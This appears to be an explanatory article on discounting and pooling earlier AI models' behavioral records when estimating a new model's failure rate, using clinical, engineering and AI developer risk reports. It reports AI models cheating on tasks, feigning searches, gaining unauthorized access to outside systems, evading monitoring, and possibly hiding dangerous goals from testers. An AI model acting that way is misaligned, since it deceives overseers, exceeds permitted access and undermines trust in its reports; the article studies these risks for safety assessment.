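# Discounting and pooling behavioral evidence across AI model versions in quantitative risk estimates

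## Estimating a new model's failure rate from older models' records

A quantitative risk estimate gives a number for how often an AI model will do a specified harmful thing, such as deceiving a user or deleting files against instructions. The most direct evidence is a record of the model's own behavior. That record is short just before release, but earlier versions in the same line may have very long ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models, which OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026.

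In statistics, borrowing means using data from one system to inform an estimate for another. Medical researchers borrow when patients are scarce. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) cites a late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, whose main analysis formally included the results of an earlier trial of the same product. AI developers more often borrow informally, by arguing that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier ones showed no serious warning signs (the continuity argument). In both cases, the earlier data come from a different system, so the estimate's reliability depends on the assumption about how much has changed.

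### Rare failures and short records

A failure is one occurrence of the harmful behavior in one run or interaction. The failure rate, θ, is the probability that a model fails in one run drawn from a stated distribution of uses. The same model can have a low θ for homework questions and a high one for long unsupervised coding jobs, so a rate means little without a specified distribution of uses. θ also covers only a behavior that someone thought to look for. The probability of encountering a kind of failure nobody has yet seen is a separate quantity, which *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds in 1,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 sessions each.

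The failures that matter most are rare, but they add up when a model is heavily used. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs and handles a million runs a day will fail about ten times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes large-scale use as turning low-probability events into "eventual certainties". Ordinary testing finds these failures slowly, so Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, try to steer the sampling toward them. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%.

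Suppose auditors have checked 100,000 runs of an old model and 3,000 runs of a new one, and found no failures in either set. They want to estimate the new model's failure rate.

The observed rate is zero, but that doesn't justify believing the true rate is zero. The usual error bar wrongly implies certainty that it is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the standard formula, the square root of p(1 − p)/n for an observed proportion p in n trials, gives an error bar of zero width when p is zero. The width is the same after 3 runs without a failure as after 3,000.

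A better answer is the failure rate above which a clean record would be surprising. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − θ)^n, which for small θ is close to e^(−nθ). That chance falls to 5% when nθ equals ln 20, or 2.996, so the corresponding failure rate is almost exactly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. For the new model, it gives 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

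The numerator of 3 applies at the 95% standard, which allows a 5% chance of seeing no failures by luck. Lowering that chance to 0.5% raises the numerator to 5.3. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this stricter tolerance to test language models on templates of school mathematics problems. For models with no failures in a million trials, it reports a failure rate between zero and 5.3 in a million.

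The weak point is the assumption that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs are 300 tasks attempted ten times each, and the model tends to fail on all ten attempts or on none, the effective sample size is closer to 300 and the bound is nearly ten times higher.

### Priors, posteriors and what a record is worth

Most formal methods for borrowing are Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about θ before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of θ; for a clean record it is the (1 − θ)^n above. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, which describes what the analyst should believe after seeing the data. θ has a 95% posterior probability of lying below the 95% upper credible bound. *Regulatory Expectations for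 Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that a classical 95% confidence interval instead guarantees that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

For pass/fail data, the calculation is simple. The analyst starts with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which covers rates from 0 to 1 and has mean a/(a + b). Adding the number of failures to a and the number of successes to b gives the posterior. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). After 3,000 runs without a failure, the new model's posterior is Beta(1, 3001), with a mean of about 3.3 in 10,000 and a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. This bound agrees with the surgeons' rule of 3/n because the Bayesian version under a uniform prior is 3/(n + 1).

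Since a and b behave like counts of past cases, their sum measures how much information a prior holds. Ji calls this sum the prior's effective sample size. When the prior comes from an older model, it is the number of new-model observations the borrowed information is equivalent to.

The effective sample size of a prior based on an old record can be far smaller than the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a case much like that of the two AI models. Radiologists have used a contrast agent for years and know that it causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead suppose that the analyst expects the new agent to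 resemble the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below five times the old risk. The beta prior that fits those two judgments has an effective sample size of 28 patients. It is so small because the analyst is unsure whether the new agent is the same as the old one, and more data on the old agent cannot settle that.

With this prior, the upper bound falls from 1.8% to 0.11%, which is probably too optimistic. The posterior mean drops to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's risk. The evidence for that drop is that all 167 patients were unharmed, which would happen 78% of the time even if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one. The problem is the prior's shape, which puts most of the probability very close to zero. Effective sample size is a useful summary of a prior, but two priors with the same effective sample size can give quite different answers.

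There is also no neutral prior to use as a default. Winkler and colleagues show that when a record contains no failures, the priors statisticians use to express ignorance give materially different results. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, lowers the new model's bound from 10 in 10,000 to about 6.4 in 10,000. The running example keeps the uniform prior because it is the more cautious of the two.

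### Pooling everything, or nothing

*A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (Hamis, Forslund and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to analyze data from several related sources. No pooling gives each source its own parameter and estimates it from that source's data alone. Complete pooling assumes one parameter generated all the data. Partial pooling gives each source its own parameter but treats these parameters as draws from a common distribution, which moves each estimate partway toward the others.

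Without pooling, the upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Complete pooling treats the two records as a single clean record of 103,000 runs, which lowers the bound to about 3/103,000, or 2.9 in 100,000. This is a 34-fold reduction. Over a million uses, it lowers the upper estimate from 1,000 failures to 29.

Very little of that improvement comes from observing the new model. If the auditors had checked 30 of its runs instead of 3,000, the pooled bound would still be 3.0 in 100,000.

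Suppose the auditors find 3 failures in the new model's 3,000 runs while the old record still has none, so the two records conflict. The new model's observed rate is 1 in 1,000, or 100 in 100,000. Complete pooling gives a posterior mean of 4/103,002, or about 3.9 in 100,000, which is about 26 times lower than the observed rate.

| New model's record | Runs counted | Posterior mean, per 100,000 runs | 95% upper bound, per 100,000 runs |
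|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 3,000 | New model only | 33 | 100 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 | Both models | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 failures in 3,000 | New model only | 133 | 258 |
| 3 failures in 3,000 | Both models | 3.9 | 7.5 |

Even the pooled upper bound, 7.5 in 100,000, is only about one-thirteenth of the observed rate. The data are also strong evidence against pooling here. If both models failed equally often, each of the three failures would have had about a 3% chance of occurring in the new model's runs, and the chance of all three occurring there would be about 1 in 40,000. The pooled calculation doesn't show this because it assumes that the two rates are equal.

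A clean record gives no such warning. A new model with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000, seven times the pooled bound, would still complete 3,000 runs without a failure 55% of the time. The old record lowers the estimate most when the new data are least able to show that the new model fails more often.

### Bias and variance

An estimate's error has two sources: variance, which is its spread over imagined repetitions of the same test, and bias, which is the gap between its average over those repetitions and the true rate. The new-only estimate (failures divided by runs) has no bias but high variance. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, then 3,000 runs will show no failures 37% of the time, one failure 37% of the time and more in the remaining cases, so the estimate can range from zero to several times the true rate. The pooled estimate varies very little, but 97% of its weight comes from the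 old model. If the new model is worse, the pooled estimate will be too low, and more testing of the old model won't correct it. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main hazard of borrowing in clinical trials, where indiscriminate use of old data that conflict with new data biases the result and produces false positive findings.

Mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias, can favor pooling even when the pooled estimate is far too low. Suppose the old model's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Complete pooling then has a lower mean squared error than the new-only estimate until the new model fails about 37 times as often as the old one. At that point the pooled estimate is, on average, about one-eighteenth of the new model's true rate. Its mean squared error is still no higher than that of the new-only estimate,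 because 3,000 runs of the new model provide so little information about rates this small.

This seems a better argument against using squared error than for pooling. Squared error penalizes an overestimate of 3 in 10,000 as much as an underestimate of the same size. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* makes the related point that an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wastes auditing effort. In a safety case the underestimate will usually be worse. That is a reason to borrow less from older models' records than minimizing squared error would imply, though it is harder to say how much less.

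Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on the assumption behind complete pooling from their attempt to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They compared this simulation with a "previous-rate baseline", which predicts that every rate will stay where it was for the preceding model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the baseline's. The baseline was closer in 6 of the 9 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 that changed by more. An old record is therefore a good guide when little has changed, but before release nobody knows which behaviors have changed.

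### Exchangeability

Complete pooling requires that individual runs be interchangeable across versions, so that shuffling the labels "old" and "new" among all 103,000 transcripts would not change what the analyst believes. Partial pooling requires only exchangeability among the versions, meaning that relabeling the versions would not change what the analyst believes about them. Their failure rates may differ, as long as the analyst has no reason to expect a particular version to have a higher rate than the others. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, apply such models to military hardware they describe as "similar but not identical", such as vehicles built on the same chassis.

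Successive AI models may or may not pass that test. Williams and colleagues measured these rates in real use, per 100,000 replies:

| Category of disallowed output | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The hate figures rise and fall with no obvious pattern, roughly as expected if the versions are exchangeable, but the violence figures rise with every version. If that rise is a real trend, the versions are not exchangeable, and GPT-5.2 is a better guide to its successor than GPT-5 is. Four versions are too few to tell whether the trend is real. The extremism figures are also based on very few cases: 2.0 in 100,000 is about four conversations in a sample of 200,000, so part of the twentyfold jump may be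 chance. Most of these behaviors are also far more common than the catastrophic ones that risk estimates are mainly meant to cover, and it is unclear whether the rates of rarer failures change by similar factors.

### Three things that can change

The old and new records can differ for reasons other than a change in the model. Wilson and Fronczyk observe that in weapons testing, the system changes over time through repair or redesign, and the test environment changes too. With AI models, the method of detecting failures can also change.

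New training can raise or lower the rate of a known failure, or create a new one. GPT-5.1 introduced a behavior that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A longer record of GPT-5's behavior would not have helped predict it.

The way people use a model can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehavior rates and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. For the categories with the largest swings, it varied more between models. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so not all of the variation within a deployment comes from users. Either way, the finding means an old record can become outdated without a new release. A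 new version may also get tools or permissions that its predecessor lacked, and then the old runs contain no examples of the situations that matter most.

Failure counts don't show whether detection has changed. If a detector catches only a fraction s of the failures, then a clean record of n runs supports a bound of 3/(sn), not 3/n. A clean log of 100,000 runs from an older model, checked by a filter that catches one failure in ten, supports no tighter a bound than 10,000 runs in which every failure would be caught. The conflict case may therefore arise because the detector improved, even if both models fail equally often. Detection can also get worse. Williams and colleagues note that spotting deception often depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its intent, and that future models may reason less legibly. An unchanged detector would then catch fewer of the failures, and a model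 that fails more often could produce a cleaner record.

A developer can partly correct for two of the three changes. If it has kept its old transcripts, it can run the new detector over them. It can also replay old conversations through the new model, as Williams and colleagues do, or reweight the old runs to match the new pattern of use. Replaying can give inaccurate rates, though. The simulation put GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking at 1.7 in 100,000, against 35.2 in real use, mainly because the replay environment did not match the real one. Reworking the old data cannot correct for a change in the model itself. Someone has to judge how far the old model's behavior carries over, or wait for enough new runs to find out.

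That judgment amounts to choosing how many of the 100,000 old runs to count as if the new model had made them. Complete pooling counts all of them, and no pooling counts none. In an invented example about a bomb, Wilson and Fronczyk count 17 earlier tests under partly realistic conditions as 7, and a less relevant set of 17 as 3. They do not derive either figure. Chen and colleagues treat a discounted record as equivalent to roughly its size multiplied by a discount weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.1, the old model's record would count as 10,000 runs, and the new model's upper bound would be about 2.3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under no pooling and 2.9 in 100,000 under complete pooling. The remaining questions are how many runs to count and what could justify that number.

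## How AI developers' risk reports use evidence from earlier models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of risk reports that use earlier models' records as evidence about new ones. They deal largely with sabotage, in which a model with access to an organization's systems tampers with them on its own initiative and makes a later catastrophe more likely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on Claude Opus 4, began the series in October 2025. Anthropic then published the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the *Risk Report* in August. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the October, February and August reports.

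In these reports Anthropic describes the weight of the earlier evidence in words:

| Date | New model | Earlier models | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Mainly Claude Sonnet 3.7 | "partial reassurance" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.5 | "sufficiently similar" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 and before | "less overall weight" than previously |
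| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Prior Anthropic models | severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely" |

### The continuity argument

The February report on Opus 4.6 sets out the continuity argument in detail. Broken into steps, it runs as follows:

1. People have used Anthropic's earlier models very widely, sometimes for high-stakes work.
2. If any of those models had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals, someone would probably have seen warning signs.
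3. Nobody has seen such signs.
4. Anthropic's training process therefore tends to produce models without dangerous goals, at least when they resemble the earlier ones.
5. The new model is similar enough to its predecessor in training and capabilities.
6. The new model is therefore very unlikely to have dangerous goals.

The argument concerns misaligned goals, which Anthropic calls coherent if they could motivate the model consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. Such a goal is a property of the whole model, so it is harder to count than a failure. A hundred thousand clean runs may be strong evidence that one model has no such goal, but that model is still only one example of what the training process produces.

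Suppose a developer had released ten models and knew that none of them had a dangerous goal. With a uniform prior on the share of models that have such a goal, the chance that the eleventh has one would be 1 in 12, and the 95% upper bound on the share would be 24%. The uniform prior is probably too pessimistic, because it gives a process that always produces dangerous goals the same weight as one that never does. Still, checking more runs of the same ten models wouldn't lower either figure.

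A conclusion as strong as "very unlikely" therefore needs evidence beyond the number of earlier models with clean records. Anthropic makes two further claims about Opus 4.6: its tests found no evidence of coherent dangerous goals, and the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests. Anthropic writes that none of the three claims is sufficient alone.

Anthropic also uses tests of the new model to argue that it is safe, not just similar to its predecessor. It thinks that the changes in scale and training were too small to make Opus 4.6 dramatically different from Opus 4.5, so it relies on the earlier record to address large differences. It thinks that testing would probably have revealed a smaller difference, such as a slightly misaligned or only partly coherent goal.

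That division of labor makes sense for goals, since a model with a half-formed goal would probably pursue it clumsily and give itself away. It works badly for rare failures, because a short test catches only large changes and the argument depends on catching small ones. The 3,000 clean runs in the running example could easily miss an increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. Anthropic concedes a similar point. It considers its argument weaker against context-dependent misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, because the argument then depends more on which situations the tests include.

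Anthropic also writes that nobody could use the argument to declare all future models safe in advance. The argument requires a predecessor with similar training that is not dramatically less capable, and a lack of warning signs despite a serious effort to find them. Even if capabilities and training methods stay the same, someone could corrupt the training data and produce a model that behaves very differently.

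### Would anyone have noticed?

The argument depends entirely on the second step. A predecessor's clean record, however long, is no evidence that it was safe if a dangerous model would have looked the same.

Anthropic itself raises the most awkward case, in which a model concludes that it must not be caught and so does nothing suspicious for many months after release. More runs wouldn't help with such a model. Suppose 80% of dangerous models would show warning signs and the other 20% would hide successfully. A clean record then cuts the odds of danger fivefold, but further runs don't cut them again. Anthropic answers that current models are very unlikely to reach this strategy without intermediate failures that would have revealed the risk. That seems reasonable as long as capabilities grow gradually. Like the first continuity argument, however, it would fail if a large jump in capabilities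 skipped the stage at which models try to hide but do it badly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how quickly the company notices problems. It describes four occasions during cybersecurity tests when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

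Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, and the company came across them only in August, while assembling material for METR. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, before Anthropic published its February report on that model and about seven months before the company found the incident.

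This supports only limited conclusions. A model that believes it is in a simulation is not obviously pursuing a hidden goal, and test transcripts may get less scrutiny than ordinary use, where an affected customer might complain. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged, and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. That is better evidence of absence than the company had in February. But the January incident involved real intrusions into outside systems, and it was missed simply because nobody had looked at the right transcripts. The claim that "we would probably have seen signs" therefore depends on how thoroughly developers search as well as on how well models can hide.

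### The pilot report and the fivefold criterion

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) used earlier models mainly as evidence about what Opus 4 could do. Its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, had been poor at scheming subtly when testers tried to make it do so. Unless Opus 4 was a large jump in capability, it too would probably get caught. Anthropic also drew on Sonnet 3.7 for three other points:

- Earlier models had not behaved very differently once released, so testing was probably a fair guide to deployment.
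- Sonnet 3.7 did not seem to encode its reasoning in a form people couldn't read, so Opus 4 probably didn't do so extensively.
- Sonnet 3.7 had behaved as expected in real use, so it was probably a trustworthy automated tester of Opus 4.

The last of these makes it hard to tell how much total weight the old evidence carries. Sonnet 3.7's record helps support both the expectation that Opus 4 is safe and confidence in some of the tests meant to check that expectation, so a hidden fault in Sonnet 3.7 could undermine both. An analyst who treated the expectation and the test results as independent would count some of the evidence twice. Anthropic says its trust in the automated testers comes primarily from dozens of hours of human review, so the overlap may be modest.

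In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low but complained that the relative importance of the evidence was unclear. It wanted Anthropic to state how much the continuity argument mattered compared with test results and informal early trials, and which evidence would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. This is close to asking for a weight, but METR gave none for its own reasoning. It worried that Opus 4 might be doing misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts, and judged this unlikely partly "based on experience with previous models".

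Anthropic also wanted the pilot's conclusion to apply to later models, so it left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's own deployment, which a newly trained model would lack. It listed circumstances that would put the conclusion in doubt, such as a large step between models. The report may no longer apply if, compared with the previous deployed model it covers, a new model goes through at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or if its initial training brings gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power.

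If an analyst used this threshold to decide whether to count the old model's 100,000 clean runs, all of them would count after a 4.9-fold increase in training and none would count after a fivefold increase. That 2% difference in training would change the upper bound on the new model's failure rate 34-fold.

Anthropic designed the criterion as a trigger for further investigation, not for this purpose. A developer that commits to a sharp trigger in advance has less room to decide afterwards that an inconveniently large change was small. But the criterion is a poor description of how evidence loses relevance, because nothing special happens to a model's behavior at a factor of five. The pilot also doesn't explain why the factor is five rather than two or ten.

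Two successive fourfold increases would each pass, although together they make a sixteenfold increase. A separate criterion limits this accumulation by comparing new models with Opus 4 itself. The report also comes into doubt if a new model's reasoning improves on Opus 4's by three months or more of early-2025 progress.

A bigger difficulty is that the amount of training a model receives may be a poor measure of how much its behavior has changed. Anthropic writes that even small amounts of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, can significantly affect alignment. It therefore expects nearly every new model to need at least a partial new audit. The only exception is a minor patch that uses less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic doesn't expect to alter alignment. If a little fine-tuning can change alignment a lot, a model far below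 the fivefold threshold could still differ significantly from its predecessor in alignment.

In practice, Anthropic didn't rely on the threshold alone. It decided that the pilot covered Opus 4.1, but only after a lightweight audit of that model. It decided that the pilot did not straightforwardly cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, citing Sonnet 4.5's greater capabilities and both models' greater awareness of being tested. Both reasons came from observing the new models rather than from the size of the training run.

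Outsiders can't easily apply the threshold either. Anthropic removed its estimate of the scale-up between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 from the public version as commercially sensitive. METR saw the estimate and considered the redaction appropriate, but could not directly verify the figure.

### Opus 4.6 and METR's disagreement

Anthropic gave earlier models more prominence in the February report by opening its first claim with its experience with them. The claim is that any model trained under Anthropic's current practices in the near future is "relatively unlikely" to have coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic kept the fivefold criterion in the list of circumstances that would cast doubt on the report.

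METR (2026) published two versions of its assessment in March, matching two drafts of Anthropic's report. In the later version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed with this general claim and rated the reasoning behind it sufficient. But it disagreed about Opus 4.6, because it thought the changes since Opus 4.5 were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's behavior could not give strong assurance about the newer model.

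The two judgments are compatible because Anthropic had made two claims of different strength. It said that a new model from this training process is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous goals, and that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to have them because it resembles Opus 4.5. METR accepted the weaker claim but doubted that the resemblance to Opus 4.5 added assurance. It called this a minor issue that was very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion.

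METR was better informed than most readers could be, because Anthropic had privately told it about the changes in scale and training and it had tested the new model itself. METR then reworded the published passage to reveal less about those changes. The two organizations had much of the same information but disagreed about whether the models were similar enough, and readers can't check which was right.

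Some of METR's results suggest how much behavior can change between two "sufficiently similar" models. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.5 cheated in 5 runs and Opus 4.6 in 19. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice Opus 4.5's rate. METR warns that neither comparison is rigorous, and it used different infrastructure and different methods of detecting cheating for the first. Anthropic, however, reported no significant increase in behavior related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), except for a moderate increase in over-eager behavior on tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface.

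In the running example, it would not matter very much if the new model failed twice as often as the old one, because the old record would still be far more informative than 3,000 new runs. But cheating is common enough to measure, whereas no one has yet counted sabotage, so nobody knows whether its rate would also change by a factor of two.

METR was much more willing to apply an earlier model's results to a newer one when those results were worrying. Its preliminary results indicated that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was switched off. METR had not yet run this test on Opus 4.6, but it expected the newer model to succeed as well. There is a good reason to treat worrying results differently. Later models in a line usually keep the abilities of earlier ones, so a predecessor's success at a task gives a rough minimum for its successor's ability, but a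 predecessor's good behavior doesn't set a minimum for how well its successor will behave. A single discount weight, applied equally to reassuring and worrying evidence, would not account for this difference.

METR agreed overall that the risk was very low but not negligible. It based this conclusion partly on Opus 4.6's own record, saying it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents.

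Evidence from a new model's own runs requires no assumption that the model resembles earlier ones, and it accumulates quickly if the model is widely used. In the running example, 100,000 clean runs of the new model would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, about the same as complete pooling gives. A model that handles a million runs a day produces that many in under two and a half hours, though someone still has to check them. Borrowing evidence from earlier models is therefore most valuable before release, when the developer is deciding whether to release the new model, and for failures so rare that even weeks of use would probably not reveal them. METR's evidence from weeks of public deployment could not have helped with the release decision.

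### Less weight for Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave the continuity argument "less overall weight" than before because the gap in capabilities between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between previous releases. It still considered the argument valid for the aspects of development most relevant to alignment. Its prior belief that training would not produce coherent misaligned goals remained "moderately strong", but it was less confident of this than it had been for earlier models.

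This is a graded discount, in which the old record counts for less as the gap grows, and it is more sensible than a threshold. Anthropic reasoned similarly about its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models. It found that small modifications to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But it had run the experiments on much less capable models, and it wrote that this significantly limited its confidence that the results would carry over.

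In the April report's section on future models, Anthropic wrote that it would probably redo the analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change its overall assessment. The section does not include the fivefold criterion, so it leaves more to the developer's discretion than a fixed threshold would.

Anthropic also changed its justification for the step about noticing. In February, it had emphasized how widely people used its models. In April, it argued that models up to Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide coherent misaligned goals across so much use. This better answers the worry that a model might patiently conceal its goals, but the argument becomes weaker with each new model. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was more reliable than its predecessors at keeping its reasoning covert. A clean record from Mythos Preview would therefore be weaker evidence about the next model than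 an equally long clean record from Opus 4.6. The record would probably also be shorter, at least from outside use, because Anthropic gave only a limited set of customers access.

An earlier model's failure rate is also of limited use because the rate, θ, covers only how often something goes wrong. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released but concluded that it posed a higher risk than any earlier one, because it was more capable and worked more autonomously. A more capable model might attempt sabotage no more often than its predecessor but succeed more often, or do more damage when it succeeds. An analyst who gave the old rate full weight would still have to estimate the consequences of the new model's failures.

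### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next report on August 14 and covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which also reported that the company had raised its misalignment rating since February. The continuity argument is now one numbered part of a larger case. Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims:

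- Claim 3.1: experience with prior Anthropic models suggests that it is "unlikely".
- Claim 3.2: experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- Claim 3.3: it is "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training processes produced it.
- Claim 3.4: it is "unlikely" given the alignment assessment of the new models.

This is closer to what METR asked for in 2025. The wording implies that experience with earlier models counts about as much as direct assessment of the new ones, and more than either argument about training. That is a lot of weight for indirect evidence, especially after the reduction in April.

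How strongly the four claims together support "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If two independent arguments each cut the odds of misalignment tenfold, together they cut the odds a hundredfold. The second adds much less if both would fail in the same situation. The arguments from experience with earlier models and from assessment of new ones could both fail if a model were good at hiding its goals. Anthropic addresses this in a separate claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes among the report's limitations.

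Another limitation on that list is that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change in propensities (how a model tends to behave) could be a break, meaning a version change after which the old record is no evidence of the new failure rate. The continuity argument can't help detect a break, because all of its evidence comes from before the change. Past smooth transitions are some reason to expect another, but there have been few of them, and the next transition may be larger than any so far.

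Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In March, by contrast, METR had asked more than two dozen questions and used the answers, along with its own measurements, to judge how much had changed since Opus 4.5. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither.

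### From words to a number

The passages that make the continuity argument in the first three reports give no number for it. In the pilot, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability of risk. Without a number for the overall risk, it is not surprising that there is none for the continuity argument, which is one input to that risk estimate.

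Anthropic does give numbers for some behavior it has observed. In the April report, its automated monitoring found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about certain unwanted actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 2 in a million completions (0.0002%). Someone estimating the same rate for the next model could start from this figure but would still have to decide how much to trust it.

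Phrases like "sufficiently similar" and "less overall weight" can be interpreted in very different ways. In the running example, if "less weight" means counting half of the old runs instead of all of them, the upper bound rises from 2.9 to 5.7 in 100,000. If it means counting a hundredth of the old runs instead of a tenth, the bound rises from 23 to 75 in 100,000, which is 13 times the bound from counting half.

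It is also unclear what the weight means. Giving an argument 90% weight might mean counting 90% of the old runs, which raises the bound only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2 in 100,000. Or it might mean a 90% chance that the old record applies in full and a 10% chance that it is irrelevant. If that 10% chance remains after the new model's tests, a 95% bound of 3.2 in 100,000 is defensible only if a model with no relevant history would have at least a 50% chance of a failure rate that low. Anthropic's concern about sudden changes fits the second reading better, though its statement that a larger gap deserves less weight could fit either.

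Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally. A joint exercise like this would be a good place to ask each company how much it relies on evidence from earlier models, and how large a change between models would make it stop.

Williams and colleagues tested a similar idea numerically on OpenAI's models. Their previous-rate baseline, which assumes a behavior will be as common in the new model as in the last one, in effect gives the continuity argument full weight. On average, it did about as well as their simulation. They could score it because the behaviors were common enough to count before and after each release. Anthropic's continuity argument is much harder to score because the company knows of no release that turned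 out to have a coherent dangerous goal.

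## Heritage data in spacecraft and power plant risk estimates

Engineers who estimate the reliability of spacecraft and nuclear power plants have quantified this kind of judgment for decades. They rarely have enough tests of a new component, so they also use heritage data, the operating or test records of earlier, similar hardware. According to *How Much Testing is Needed to Manage Supportability Risks for Beyond-LEO Missions?* (Owens and de Weck, 2019), engineers relying on testing alone would need 16,094 failure-free hours of testing, nearly two years, to show with 80% confidence that a spacecraft component fails less than once in 10,000 hours on average.

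### From an old record to a prior

An analyst first chooses comparable systems and fits a distribution to their failure data. The analyst then widens the distribution to allow for differences in design and use, and updates it with test results from the new system.

If the old records count attempts, such as launches, the analyst fits a beta distribution. If they count operating time, the analyst usually fits a gamma distribution, Gamma(α, β), with mean α/β, where α behaves like the number of past failures and β like the time over which they occurred. The analyst updates either distribution by addition. For the gamma distribution, new failures add to α and new operating time adds to β.

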